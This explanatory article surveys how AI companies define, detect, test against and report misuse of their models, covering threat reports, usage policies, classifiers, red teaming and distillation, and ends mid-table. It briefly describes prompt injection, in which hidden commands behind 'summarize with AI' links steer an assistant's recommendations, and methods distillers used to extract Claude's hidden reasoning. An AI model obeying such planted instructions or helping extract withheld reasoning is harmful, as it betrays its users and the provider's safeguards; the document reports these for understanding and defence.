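# Misuse of AI systems and what companies report doing about it

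## What AI misuse is and where companies report it

A person misuses an AI system when they use it to cause harm or to break the provider's rules. People have used chatbots, image generators and coding assistants to commit fraud, break into computer networks, spread propaganda under false names and track dissidents. The companies that build these systems publish reports on such cases and on their countermeasures, and much of what outsiders know about misuse comes from those reports.

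In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, described a fairly ordinary case of misuse in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*. A network of people very likely based in Cambodia had used ChatGPT to run several kinds of scam at once, posing as romantic partners, investment experts and police officers. They used it to write and translate messages to their targets and to produce images of forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared what it had learned with other companies and the authorities.

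Many of the requests in such a case would be harmless coming from somebody else. For example, many people ask a chatbot to translate an affectionate message. The purpose makes it misuse, and a company usually has to infer that purpose from a pattern of requests. A request for a forged passport is easier to recognize as misuse.

A use can also meet only one of the two parts of the definition. Someone who opens an account from a country the provider does not serve breaks its rules but may harm nobody, while someone else may find a harmful use that the rules do not cover.

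### What misuse is not

Three other kinds of problem can be mistaken for misuse. One is malfunction, in which the system fails although the user has done nothing wrong. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a possible malfunction in Copilot Health, a service that answers health questions. The developers worried that it might draw an answer from an unknown personal blog instead of a credible medical source.

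An honest mistake by a user is another separate case. The same developers imagined a person who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. Even a factually correct answer could then mislead them. Microsoft foresaw both problems before release and does not report that either happened.

In prompt injection, the wrongdoer is someone other than the user, who hides instructions in material that an AI will read. The AI may follow them as if its user had given them. Microsoft describes links, often behind "summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, that carry a hidden command for the user's assistant to favour certain products or sources in later recommendations.

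The distinctions matter mostly because the remedies differ. Developers fix a malfunction by changing the product. They can reduce honest errors by having the system ask a follow-up question, as Copilot Health does. They counter prompt injection by training or instructing the model to treat outside text as untrusted. Misuse calls for action against a person, such as a refusal or a ban, but banning the user in the "summarize" case would punish the victim.

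Companies do not always count these categories separately, so a total for "AI incidents" is a poor measure of how much misuse occurred. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported problems, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Malicious use was among the most frequent subjects, as was command injection, a security flaw that lets an attacker insert commands.

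### Models, platforms and applications

Microsoft divides its AI products into three layers, a division that is useful for other companies too. A model is the trained system. A platform is a service that lets other developers access models and build on them. An application is a finished product that people use directly. MAI-Image-2, a Microsoft model that turns written descriptions into pictures, spans all three layers because customers can build on it through the platform Foundry and the public can use it in the application Bing Image Creator.

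What a company can see depends on whether it develops the model, runs the platform or runs the application. A model's developer knows its training data and test results. If the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run a copy on their own machine, and the developer can't see what they do with it. Microsoft has released the weights of Fara-7B, a small model that operates a computer on a user's behalf. A platform operator can see the requests from a customer's software and the answers it receives, but often doesn't know who the customer's own users are. An application operator can see the most because it has the account, the conversation, the uploaded files and any complaints.

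This is why companies tend to limit their statements about detection to their own products. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) covers monitoring for signs of misuse "of our consumer products". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how it finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in uploads only for its "first-party services", meaning those it runs itself. Neither phrase includes products that other companies have built on the same models.

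Even at its fullest, a company's view of misuse is limited to its own service. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI places AI companies between "upstream" providers, such as web hosts and software developers, and "downstream" platforms, such as social media, where the finished material reaches the public. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp. It could read what the scammers asked ChatGPT for, and it estimated from the scammers' own communications that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

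Each company sees even less of an operation that uses several companies' models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI describes a likely Russian influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its operators had ChatGPT write prompts for videos and apparently meant to feed them to other models. If so, OpenAI would have had the prompts and another company the videos.

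### The basic tools

An AI provider's usage policy states what people may not do with its AI. Google calls its version a Prohibited Use Policy. A policy alone doesn't stop misuse, so providers also need ways to detect violations.

The most common tool is a classifier, an automated model that labels a request, an output or an account as likely or unlikely to break a rule. Typically it produces a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which the system steps in. A stricter threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent people. When Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1, the predecessor of MAI-Image-2, it found that the model might draw children even when the prompt didn't explicitly ask for them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted some false alarms. Another company could reasonably have chosen a different threshold, and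 a statement that a product "uses classifiers" doesn't include that choice.

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, called a hash, with a list of hashes of known illegal files. A match is strong evidence, but the method finds only files already on the list, so it does little to detect images that a model has just generated. This is one reason to combine it with classifiers, as Anthropic does when it looks for CSAM in uploads.

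Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it cause harm. Google's content red team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, and Microsoft's AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations. These counts may not be comparable, since an "exercise" and an "operation" may involve quite different amounts of work.

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model ignore its safeguards, for instance by putting a forbidden request in code or in odd phrasing. Red teamers spend some of their time writing them. Jailbreaks come from the user, whereas in prompt injection the hostile text comes from someone else. Writing a jailbreak isn't misuse when a tester has permission, and a scammer can misuse a model without one by simply asking it to translate a love letter.

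### Four kinds of document

Companies report on all this in four main kinds of document, and each answers a different question.

The oldest is the annual responsible AI report, a company's general account of how it governs, tests and monitors its AI. Google published its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) in February 2025 and described it as the sixth in a yearly series, which it traces back to the AI principles it adopted in 2018. Microsoft executives Hutson and Crampton write in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that the company published its first report in May 2024. Microsoft published its second in June 2025 and its third in September 2026, introducing the third in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026).

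These reports are good evidence about procedure. Microsoft, for example, states that it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, but a reader cannot tell from that number whether the reviews prevented any abuse. The reports give little space to actual cases. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit helped police dismantle a fraud network that used AI against older adults, and the company's 2026 edition covers this in one sentence. Companies also use the reports to present themselves well. Google's 2026 edition has whole pages on flood forecasting and screening for eye disease.

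Threat intelligence reports describe particular cases of misuse that a company investigated and stopped. OpenAI began its series on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*. A threat actor is a person or group that deliberately uses a system for harm, and the ones in this report had links to governments. OpenAI concluded that its models gave them "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cybersecurity tasks. That judgement was about the models of early 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for today's. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and again in September 2026.

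Only a case study can show what the AI contributed and what people did without it. In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian operation that had set up a fake research centre for Latin America. Much of what the centre published was apparently original work by local employees who did not know whom they worked for, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT helped with other parts, including fake leaked documents.

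Case studies cannot show how common each kind of misuse is, because companies pick them for interest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven kinds of harm, from surveillance to biological misuse, but the space it gives each one does not indicate how common that harm is. Undetected cases are missing altogether. Hand-picked cases support claims about methods much better than claims about frequency. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), for example, concludes from two years of reports that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

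Enforcement figures give some indication of volume. Anthropic (2025) opened a Transparency Hub on 27 February 2025 with counts of banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, government requests for data and reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives companies' reports of CSAM. The first figures covered July to December 2024, and the company has since published figures for later half-years. They cover everyone the company acted against, including routine cases, but contain almost no information about what those people did. The bans also include accounts that broke Anthropic's terms of service or its rules on supported regions, so the total is not a count of harmful misuse.

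The last kind is the filing required by law. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), for instance, accompanies templates that European rules prescribe, some for numbers and some for text. Because the company does not choose the questions, filings should be easier to compare than voluntary reports, but they cover only the services and subjects the law applies to.

Each of these would cover the Cambodian network differently. OpenAI's threat report describes it in a page or two. A table of enforcement figures would include it only in a total, and an annual report might mention it in a line about fraud, if at all.

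### The NIST scheme

Microsoft's 2026 report and Google's 2025 edition share an outline, which comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, sorts the work on AI risks into four functions:

- Govern: set policies and see that people carry them out.
- Map: identify the risks that apply to a given system.
- Measure: assess those risks and how well the safeguards against them work.
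- Manage: put safeguards in place until the risk is acceptable.

To address romance scams, for example, a company would forbid fraud in its usage policy (Govern), list romance scams among its chatbot's risks (Map), have testers try to run one (Measure), and then add a classifier or change how the model responds (Manage). The work continues after launch because scammers adapt. Microsoft therefore adds a Release step, in which reviewers decide whether a product may be released, and repeats mapping, measuring and managing afterwards.

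Misuse comes up at nearly every step. Under Govern, Google lists its Prohibited Use Policies, and Microsoft describes a framework for advanced capabilities that someone could misuse to threaten national security. Under Map, Google lists its research on misuse, including how government-backed groups try to use AI. Microsoft puts red teaming under Measure and classifiers against disallowed content under Manage. At the Release step, Microsoft requires an extra review if "foreseeable use or misuse" of a product could, among other things, seriously injure someone or restrict their human rights. After release, Microsoft's security staff search the logs of M365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, for jailbreak attempts spread over several messages.

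This structure helps a company show that it has a process for every risk, but it makes information about fraud harder to find, because that information is spread across chapters that also cover malfunctions and emotional dependence on chatbots. Microsoft does include a short passage specifically on misuse in its discussion of the year's trends.

Google has since switched to its own outline. Its 2026 edition has seven headings: research, policies and frameworks, testing, mitigation, launch review and reporting, monitoring and enforcement, and governance forums. The search for misuse after launch now clearly belongs under monitoring and enforcement. Anyone comparing the two editions has to match up the headings first. For example, red teaming has moved from Measure to testing.

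## Deciding which uses count as misuse

A general rule against causing harm is hard to apply. Two reviewers can disagree about whether the same conversation about a virus is dangerous, and nobody can train a classifier to recognize harm in the abstract. Providers therefore divide the rule into categories, list typical violations under each and add exceptions.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* narrows a broad aim to a rule that people can apply. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas in its entry *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy's stated aim is to prevent "real-world harm". One category under that aim is fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices, which include phishing. Phishing in turn includes making websites that mimic legitimate ones. At that level of detail, a reviewer can see whether a page imitates a bank's login screen,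 and engineers can train a classifier on examples of such pages.

Anthropic allows some risky uses under certain conditions. For example, an employer may use Claude to rank job applicants if the applicants know that AI was involved and a qualified person reviews the ranking before it affects a decision.

The company also separates the policy from the software that enforces it. Its real-time safeguards may block a request that does not violate the policy. In some fields, such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, users can apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

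### Categories that are too broad or too narrow

Until September 2025, Anthropic banned all lobbying and campaign content because it did not know how AI-generated material would affect democratic processes. Users told the company that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced the ban with narrower rules against deception, disruption and voter targeting. The harm done by an overly broad category is easy to overlook, since threat reports describe the people a company caught and not the researchers who were refused.

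A definition of misuse that is too narrow lets dangerous work through. In 2026 Anthropic found two researchers using Claude to work on venoms and toxins. One of them built a system for designing new molecules based on venoms. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the system could also have produced paralysing agents. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through by design. The company had built it to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and these compounds were new.

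A broader classifier would have stopped the painkiller research too. Changing what the classifier blocks doesn't help much when a helpful request and a dangerous one may be identical, and Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. Even information about the user may not show whether a request is misuse. Another case involved a grant application for work on the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to make a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

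Categories also go out of date. Anthropic's 2025 revision added a section on breaking into computers and networks, after the company had released tools that let Claude write software and operate a computer.

### The lists compared

The table below compares four current documents. The columns for Anthropic and Microsoft show the kinds of misuse each company describes in its 2026 report. The other columns show the rules in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last changed in December 2024.

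| Kind of harm | Anthropic, threat report | Microsoft, passage on misuse | OpenAI, usage policy | Google, usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Cyber exploits | Yes | Malware, phishing, disruption of services |
| Scams and fraud | Yes | Fraud, impersonation, social engineering | Yes | Yes |
| Influence operations | Yes | Not named | Election interference, campaigning, impersonation | Deceptive claims about democratic processes or about who made the content |
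| Surveillance | Yes | Not named | Monitoring or profiling without authorization | Tracking without consent |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Conventional weapons | Yes | Not named | Yes, including procurement | Not named |
| Distillation | Yes | Not named | Training substitutes for OpenAI's models | Not named |
| Deepfakes of real people | No separate area | Yes | Confusing use of a likeness without consent | Intimate images, deceptive impersonation |
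| Child sexual abuse | No separate area | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Severe risks from a model's capabilities | Outside this document | Separate Frontier Governance Framework | Outside this document | Separate Frontier Safety Framework |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI name conventional weapons and distillation as kinds of misuse. Google may still prohibit using its models to design missiles, since it bans help with illegal activities in general. But a company without a separate category for weapons can't easily count weapons cases, so the absence of such cases from its reports is only weak evidence that they are rare.

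Anthropic also forbids much that falls outside its seven areas, including CSAM, incitement to violence and the promotion of suicide. The companies' policies differ on some uses. Anthropic and Google ban sexually explicit material in general, while OpenAI names only sexual violence, intimate content made without consent and sexual material involving minors. Only OpenAI lists real-money gambling.

Google gives its reviewers the most discretion. It said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewritten policy added no new prohibitions but allowed for exceptions. The company may now permit an otherwise forbidden use for educational, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm.

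The two frontier frameworks in the last row deal with what a model can do, before anyone has misused it. Google sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks if the company took no countermeasures. They cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Microsoft also tracks loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. That isn't misuse, so not everything under such a framework counts as misuse.

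### Sorting by tactic or by actor

The usage policies sort misuse mainly by harm, which suits enforcement because a reviewer needs to know which rule somebody broke. Researchers often sort misuse by tactic, meaning how a person uses the AI.

Google DeepMind published an early scheme for classifying misuse in *Generative AI Misuse* (2024). Its researchers collected about 200 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and took provisional categories from earlier literature. Two of them then read each report independently to identify the tactics, and the team revised the categories as new patterns appeared. The most common tactics were imitating real people and fabricating evidence, usually to sway opinion, commit fraud or make money. Most cases required little technical skill.

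The researchers acknowledged that covert operations and novel tactics might be underreported. The study also predates the AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) that appear throughout the 2026 threat reports. Its finding about skill is best read as describing 2023 and early 2024.

Readers can compare tactics across companies even when the companies' harm categories differ. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) compares tactics in abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and finds that threat actors mostly used language models to gather information, write and debug malicious software, and produce text for phishing and other deception. They worked faster as a result but rarely attempted a new kind of attack.

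Later taxonomies cover what can go wrong with an AI system, not only what people do with AI. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) separates technical threats from harmful content, which it divides into 25 categories. Its technical threats include those involving agents and the supply of data and models. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) groups deliberate misuse and attacks on AI systems separately from unintentional failures, because defending against an adversary and checking quality are different disciplines.

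The definition of misuse affects any count of it. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) treats misuse as one of nine domains and includes in it prompt injection and "shadow AI", the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. But the victim of a prompt injection hasn't misused anything, and an employee who summarizes minutes with an unapproved chatbot may not harm anyone. The same study classified 133 incidents from 2019 to 2025 and found that unreliable outputs and biases were the most common problems.

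Investigators have reason to sort misuse by actor rather than by harm. Anthropic describes an account linked to Iran whose owner compiled recommendations for targeting US naval forces and also designed software for domestic surveillance. Sorting by harm would split this case into two entries and lose the connection between them. Anthropic therefore gives each actor a code beginning with GTG, for Generative Threat Group. To sort this way, investigators need to find out which accounts belong together and, ideally, who runs them. Anthropic says the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it, because AI gives lone operators abilities that used to require a team.

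### Sorting by severity: Microsoft's Bug Bar

A severity scale helps staff decide what to deal with first. Microsoft publishes its scale for AI flaws, called the Bug Bar. Microsoft (2023) added it to its existing ratings for ordinary software so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss a reported flaw in the same terms.

Microsoft rates a security flaw mainly by its consequences. If an attacker can use prompt injection to steal another user's data without that user clicking on anything, the flaw is Critical. If the attack works only after a click, the rating drops to Important. For flaws that leak information, the rating depends on how confidential the information is. A method of reconstructing training records is rated Important if the records are confidential and Low if they are public. Staff also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit.

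Microsoft lists "malicious uses" among content-related issues, which staff classify only as in scope or out of scope for investigation, with no severity rating. A chatbot that gives usable instructions for a nerve agent could therefore get the same label as one that swears at a customer. The "malicious uses" category covers output that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed for harmful acts, particularly if the information is not widely available. To decide whether an issue is in scope, staff consider factors such as the depth of the answer and whether the user could have found it elsewhere.

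In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes the Bug Bar as defining "categories and severity levels" for both security flaws and content issues, but the published scale has severity levels only for security flaws.

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains that the scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The scale would rate only the jailbreak, so a company would still have to judge what the person did with it.

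### Four hard cases

Anthropic found a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. The manager wanted oxygen systems for an aircrew, several thousand space-grade solar wafers and German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. Claude helped find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents. Anthropic calls the requests "individually mundane", and any purchasing clerk might make them.

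Taken together, the messages were less innocent. The emails to suppliers hid who would receive the goods, and the manager's briefings to the bureau's director described shipping through third countries as a way around European trade controls. A classifier that scores one message at a time might catch the briefings but would probably miss nearly everything else.

Even when you look at the whole account, it isn't obvious which rule applies. Anthropic currently forbids evading export controls to acquire weapons, but a magnetometer is not a weapon. The catch-all ban on illegal activity refers to laws "in your jurisdiction", and a buyer in Moscow may break no Russian law by evading European controls. OpenAI bans the procurement of weapons, which leaves a similar gap. Anthropic banned the account for violating its usage policy and its regional rules, but didn't say which clause of the policy. It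 filed the case under conventional weapons, although one of the five strands of work was a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit. To fit this case, a rule would have to mention dual-use goods and hidden buyers, and staff would have to apply it to the whole account.

**Security research.** A professional tester and a criminal may both ask a model to find a weakness in the same login page. They differ in whether they have the owner's permission, which can't be determined from the code. Anthropic exempts lawful work on systems that the user owns, that the owner has authorized, or that falls within a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Users can also apply to a Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. Collecting bounties doesn't prove good faith, though. One attacker in the September report had extorted two companies and claimed to have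 collected bounties from both.

Companies are less permissive about research on the AI's own safeguards. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its prior authorization, and OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing". An independent researcher who breaks a model's safeguards to report the weakness can therefore violate a company's policy without harming anyone, and may lose their account.

Suppose a candidate's staff use ChatGPT to write 50 versions of a truthful email for different groups of voters and send them under the candidate's name. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids all users to produce campaign messages at scale or automate their distribution, even if a person reviews each message first. OpenAI says it wants to give the public more time to adapt to AI. The staff may still use ChatGPT for a speech the candidate will deliver, and OpenAI's *Election information and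 safeguards in 2026* (2026) also permits planning, translation and everyday writing.

Google and Anthropic emphasize deception. Google bans misleading claims about democratic processes, and the election uses Anthropic now bans involve deceiving voters, intimidating them or disrupting the vote. Both companies would probably accept the 50 emails if the campaign did not hide that AI had written them, whereas OpenAI could count the same emails as political misuse.

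**Use from an unsupported country.** Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, but people there reach it through proxy services and false identities. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic's regional restrictions are useful to it even when harm is hard to prove. It banned the venom and toxin researchers' accounts for evading those restrictions, without asserting that the researchers meant any harm. Staff who record such a ban should note both the rule that was broken and the suspected harm.

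### Distillation

Distillation means training a "student" model to give answers similar to those a stronger "teacher" model gave to a large number of questions. This is an ordinary way to make a smaller and cheaper model, and Anthropic calls it legitimate. The company uses the term illicit distillation for an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's abilities without authorization.

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of such campaigns against Claude. It gave the number of exchanges with the model for five of them. The daily averages below are these totals divided by the number of days, assuming that Alibaba and Moonshot were active throughout all three months.

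| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

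The totals cover different periods, so comparing them directly is misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Also, not every exchange became training material. Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model, and Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Zhipu used Claude largely to clean up answers it had already collected.

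Several of the companies wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes before its final answer. Anthropic withholds the full text of these steps to make copying harder. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved a coded reference to the hidden reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text.

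One reason to call this abuse is how the companies gained access. They went through resellers who created thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys, which is fraud whatever the purpose. The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek also exposed their customers by passing their conversations to Anthropic, probably without telling them. Some of these conversations contained working passwords or internal company documents.

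Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that copying their models is a safety risk, because a copy may gain the abilities without learning to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI gives this reason for restricting the use of its outputs in training. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges had little to do with either subject.

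The reply is that distillation is a common technique and that it harms a competitor. A company that learns from Claude's answers isn't defrauding or attacking the public by doing so, and the result may be a cheaper model that many people can use. Anthropic and OpenAI have an obvious commercial interest in preventing that, and their rules cover much more than covert campaigns. Anthropic forbids anyone to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without its authorization. OpenAI forbids customers even to score or rank training data with its models if the data is for a competing product. A small firm that pays for its account under its own name could break either rule. The Next Web reports that Beijing has rejected similar claims that a US intelligence advisory made against six Chinese companies.

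Both sides have a point, because they are partly talking about different acts. Stealing access keys and exposing customers' data harm third parties, and would be misuse even if nobody trained a model. Training on the answers breaks the provider's rules, but whether it endangers the public depends on whether the safety argument is right. That argument is plausible, though the only research Anthropic cites for it is Anthropic's own.

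Microsoft's Bug Bar classifies using a model's responses to build a functionally equivalent copy as "model theft", and the flaw that allowed it can be rated Critical. A company that classifies this kind of copying, known as distillation, in this way treats it as a security problem for engineers to fix, and may leave it out of its misuse reports.

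## Testing and limiting a model before release

After deciding which uses to forbid, a company has to find out how much a new model would help with them and reduce that help before public release. Companies usually list the likely misuse, filter the training data, test the model on its own, add filters, test again, and then release in stages. Microsoft describes this work in a case study of its image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, launched in autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

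### Listing foreseeable misuse

The image models' developers focused on explicit violence, nudity and dangers to children. Microsoft drew up a broader list of risks, including help with cyberattacks, for MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model.

At this step, a company decides how many risks to list. Each one takes time to test and usually leads to a safeguard that blocks some innocent requests. Omitting a risk does no harm until someone misuses the model in that way, but nobody designs a test for an unlisted risk. A forged passport or a fake photograph of a politician may contain no violence, nudity or children, so tests for those risks could miss it. Elsewhere in the same report, Microsoft names deepfakes and impersonation as growing forms of misuse. Its general filters may cover them, but the case study doesn't describe a test for either.

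The company keeps a central catalogue of dozens of risks so that teams don't have to start from scratch. Staff update it using red teaming, customer feedback, past incidents and outside research.

### Filtering the training data

A model has trouble depicting or explaining what it never learned. Microsoft's teams therefore removed explicit violence and images of child sexual exploitation from the data before training the image models.

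Mistakes in filtering dangerous material out of training data are expensive. If a company removes too much, it has to repeat some of the training to put back what it should have kept, whereas it can change a deployed classifier's threshold at any time. If it removes too little, the model learns the dangerous material anyway.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of filtering by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. They used two filters, both of which searched each document for terms on a blocklist. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. The milder one used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the final phase, and kept nearly half of them.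 A keyword filter alone therefore discards a lot of harmless biology. Even so, the researchers saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities, and running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, whereas safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within several hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. The researchers also tested knowledge with exam questions about related biology, which don't directly measure whether a model could help make a weapon.

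This resistance matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, because the company can then no longer screen requests, watch for misuse or close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests, but filling gaps in its knowledge is harder.

### What filtering cost Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (weights), before publishing the weights in November 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during the later stages of training. The company traced the rise to security-related content in the general data and security exercises among the practice tasks, so it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

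Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and tested both. Each version received the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Moonshot's scores for two other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
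|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

Limiting a model's hacking ability also hinders defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The model's ordinary coding ability seems little affected. The released version scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A score for the unfiltered version on the same test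 would be better evidence.

One likely reason filtering achieved less here than in the biology experiment is that answering virology questions requires particular facts, whereas breaking into a program draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately preserved. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, which had probably already learned much of what the company later filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start, although their models had only 6.9 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth as many as Moonshot's.

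Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may have met that aim, since stronger closed models exist. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the released model matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three simulated computer networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

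### Testing the bare model and adding filters

Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1 in five steps:

1. The team ran the bare model without external safeguards and gave it hostile prompts, including jailbreaks. It produced what the company calls a "limited set" of harmful or misaligned images.
2. They switched on classifiers that screen both the user's prompt and the finished picture. Another component, the prompt enhancer, rewrites the user's description before the model receives it, which also lowers the risk.
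3. They tried the company's own collections of adversarial prompts with the filters on. A small number of images needed a closer look, most of them mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors.
4. They repeated the exercise on a public benchmarking platform. The improved filters blocked more images, and the team judged the remaining cases highly ambiguous.
5. They looked specifically at child safety and tightened the threshold.

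Testing a model with its filters off is useful even if the public will never use it in that form, because a test with the filters on can't distinguish a harmless model from a harmful one behind a good filter. The difference matters when a jailbreak gets past the filter, or when another product uses the same model with different filters.

Screening both prompts and pictures takes more computing than screening only one, but each check can catch what the other misses. The prompt about people jumping on a trampoline contained nothing for a text filter to block, yet the model might still have drawn children. A team that keeps adjusting its filters against its own prompts may end up with filters that work well mainly on those prompts, which is why the fourth step uses a public benchmark.

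The clearest drawback was in the fifth step, where Microsoft accepted more false alarms because failures involving children are so serious. The company doesn't publish how many more harmful images the new threshold stops or how many more harmless ones it blocks, so outsiders can't assess that choice.

MAI-Image-2 started with the same filters. Before offering it to other developers on the Foundry platform, Microsoft tested it again and filtered images of children more strictly. In its own applications, the company also uses hidden instructions that steer the model towards a more cautious answer when a request looks risky. Steering annoys fewer innocent users than refusal does, but it depends more on how the model behaves.

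Automated "image judges" check finished pictures and can examine far more of them than people can, but they make mistakes. Microsoft researchers found "significant validity gaps" in safety evaluations where one AI system assesses another's output. A company that relies on such a judge should therefore have people check a sample of its decisions, including the images it passed.

### What 2,000 images can establish

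People at Microsoft also reviewed more than 2,000 images that MAI-Image-2 had produced during private benchmarking. They identified a "very small number" as potentially harmful and described these as ambiguous, giving the example of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The safety system had blocked all sexualized or exploitative content involving children. The company rated the model's risk as low.

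The case study gives no failure rates. A "very small number" could be two images or 20, and the company doesn't say how many images it generated in its tests of MAI-Image-1.

Even a perfect result would have left a good deal of doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewers had found nothing harmful in 2,000 images. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* harmless images in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 2,000 images, that is 0.15%. If the public then made ten million images, up to 15,000 could be harmful. The table applies the same calculation to larger reviews.

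| Images reviewed, none harmful | Highest plausible failure rate | Harmful images in ten million |
|---|---|---|
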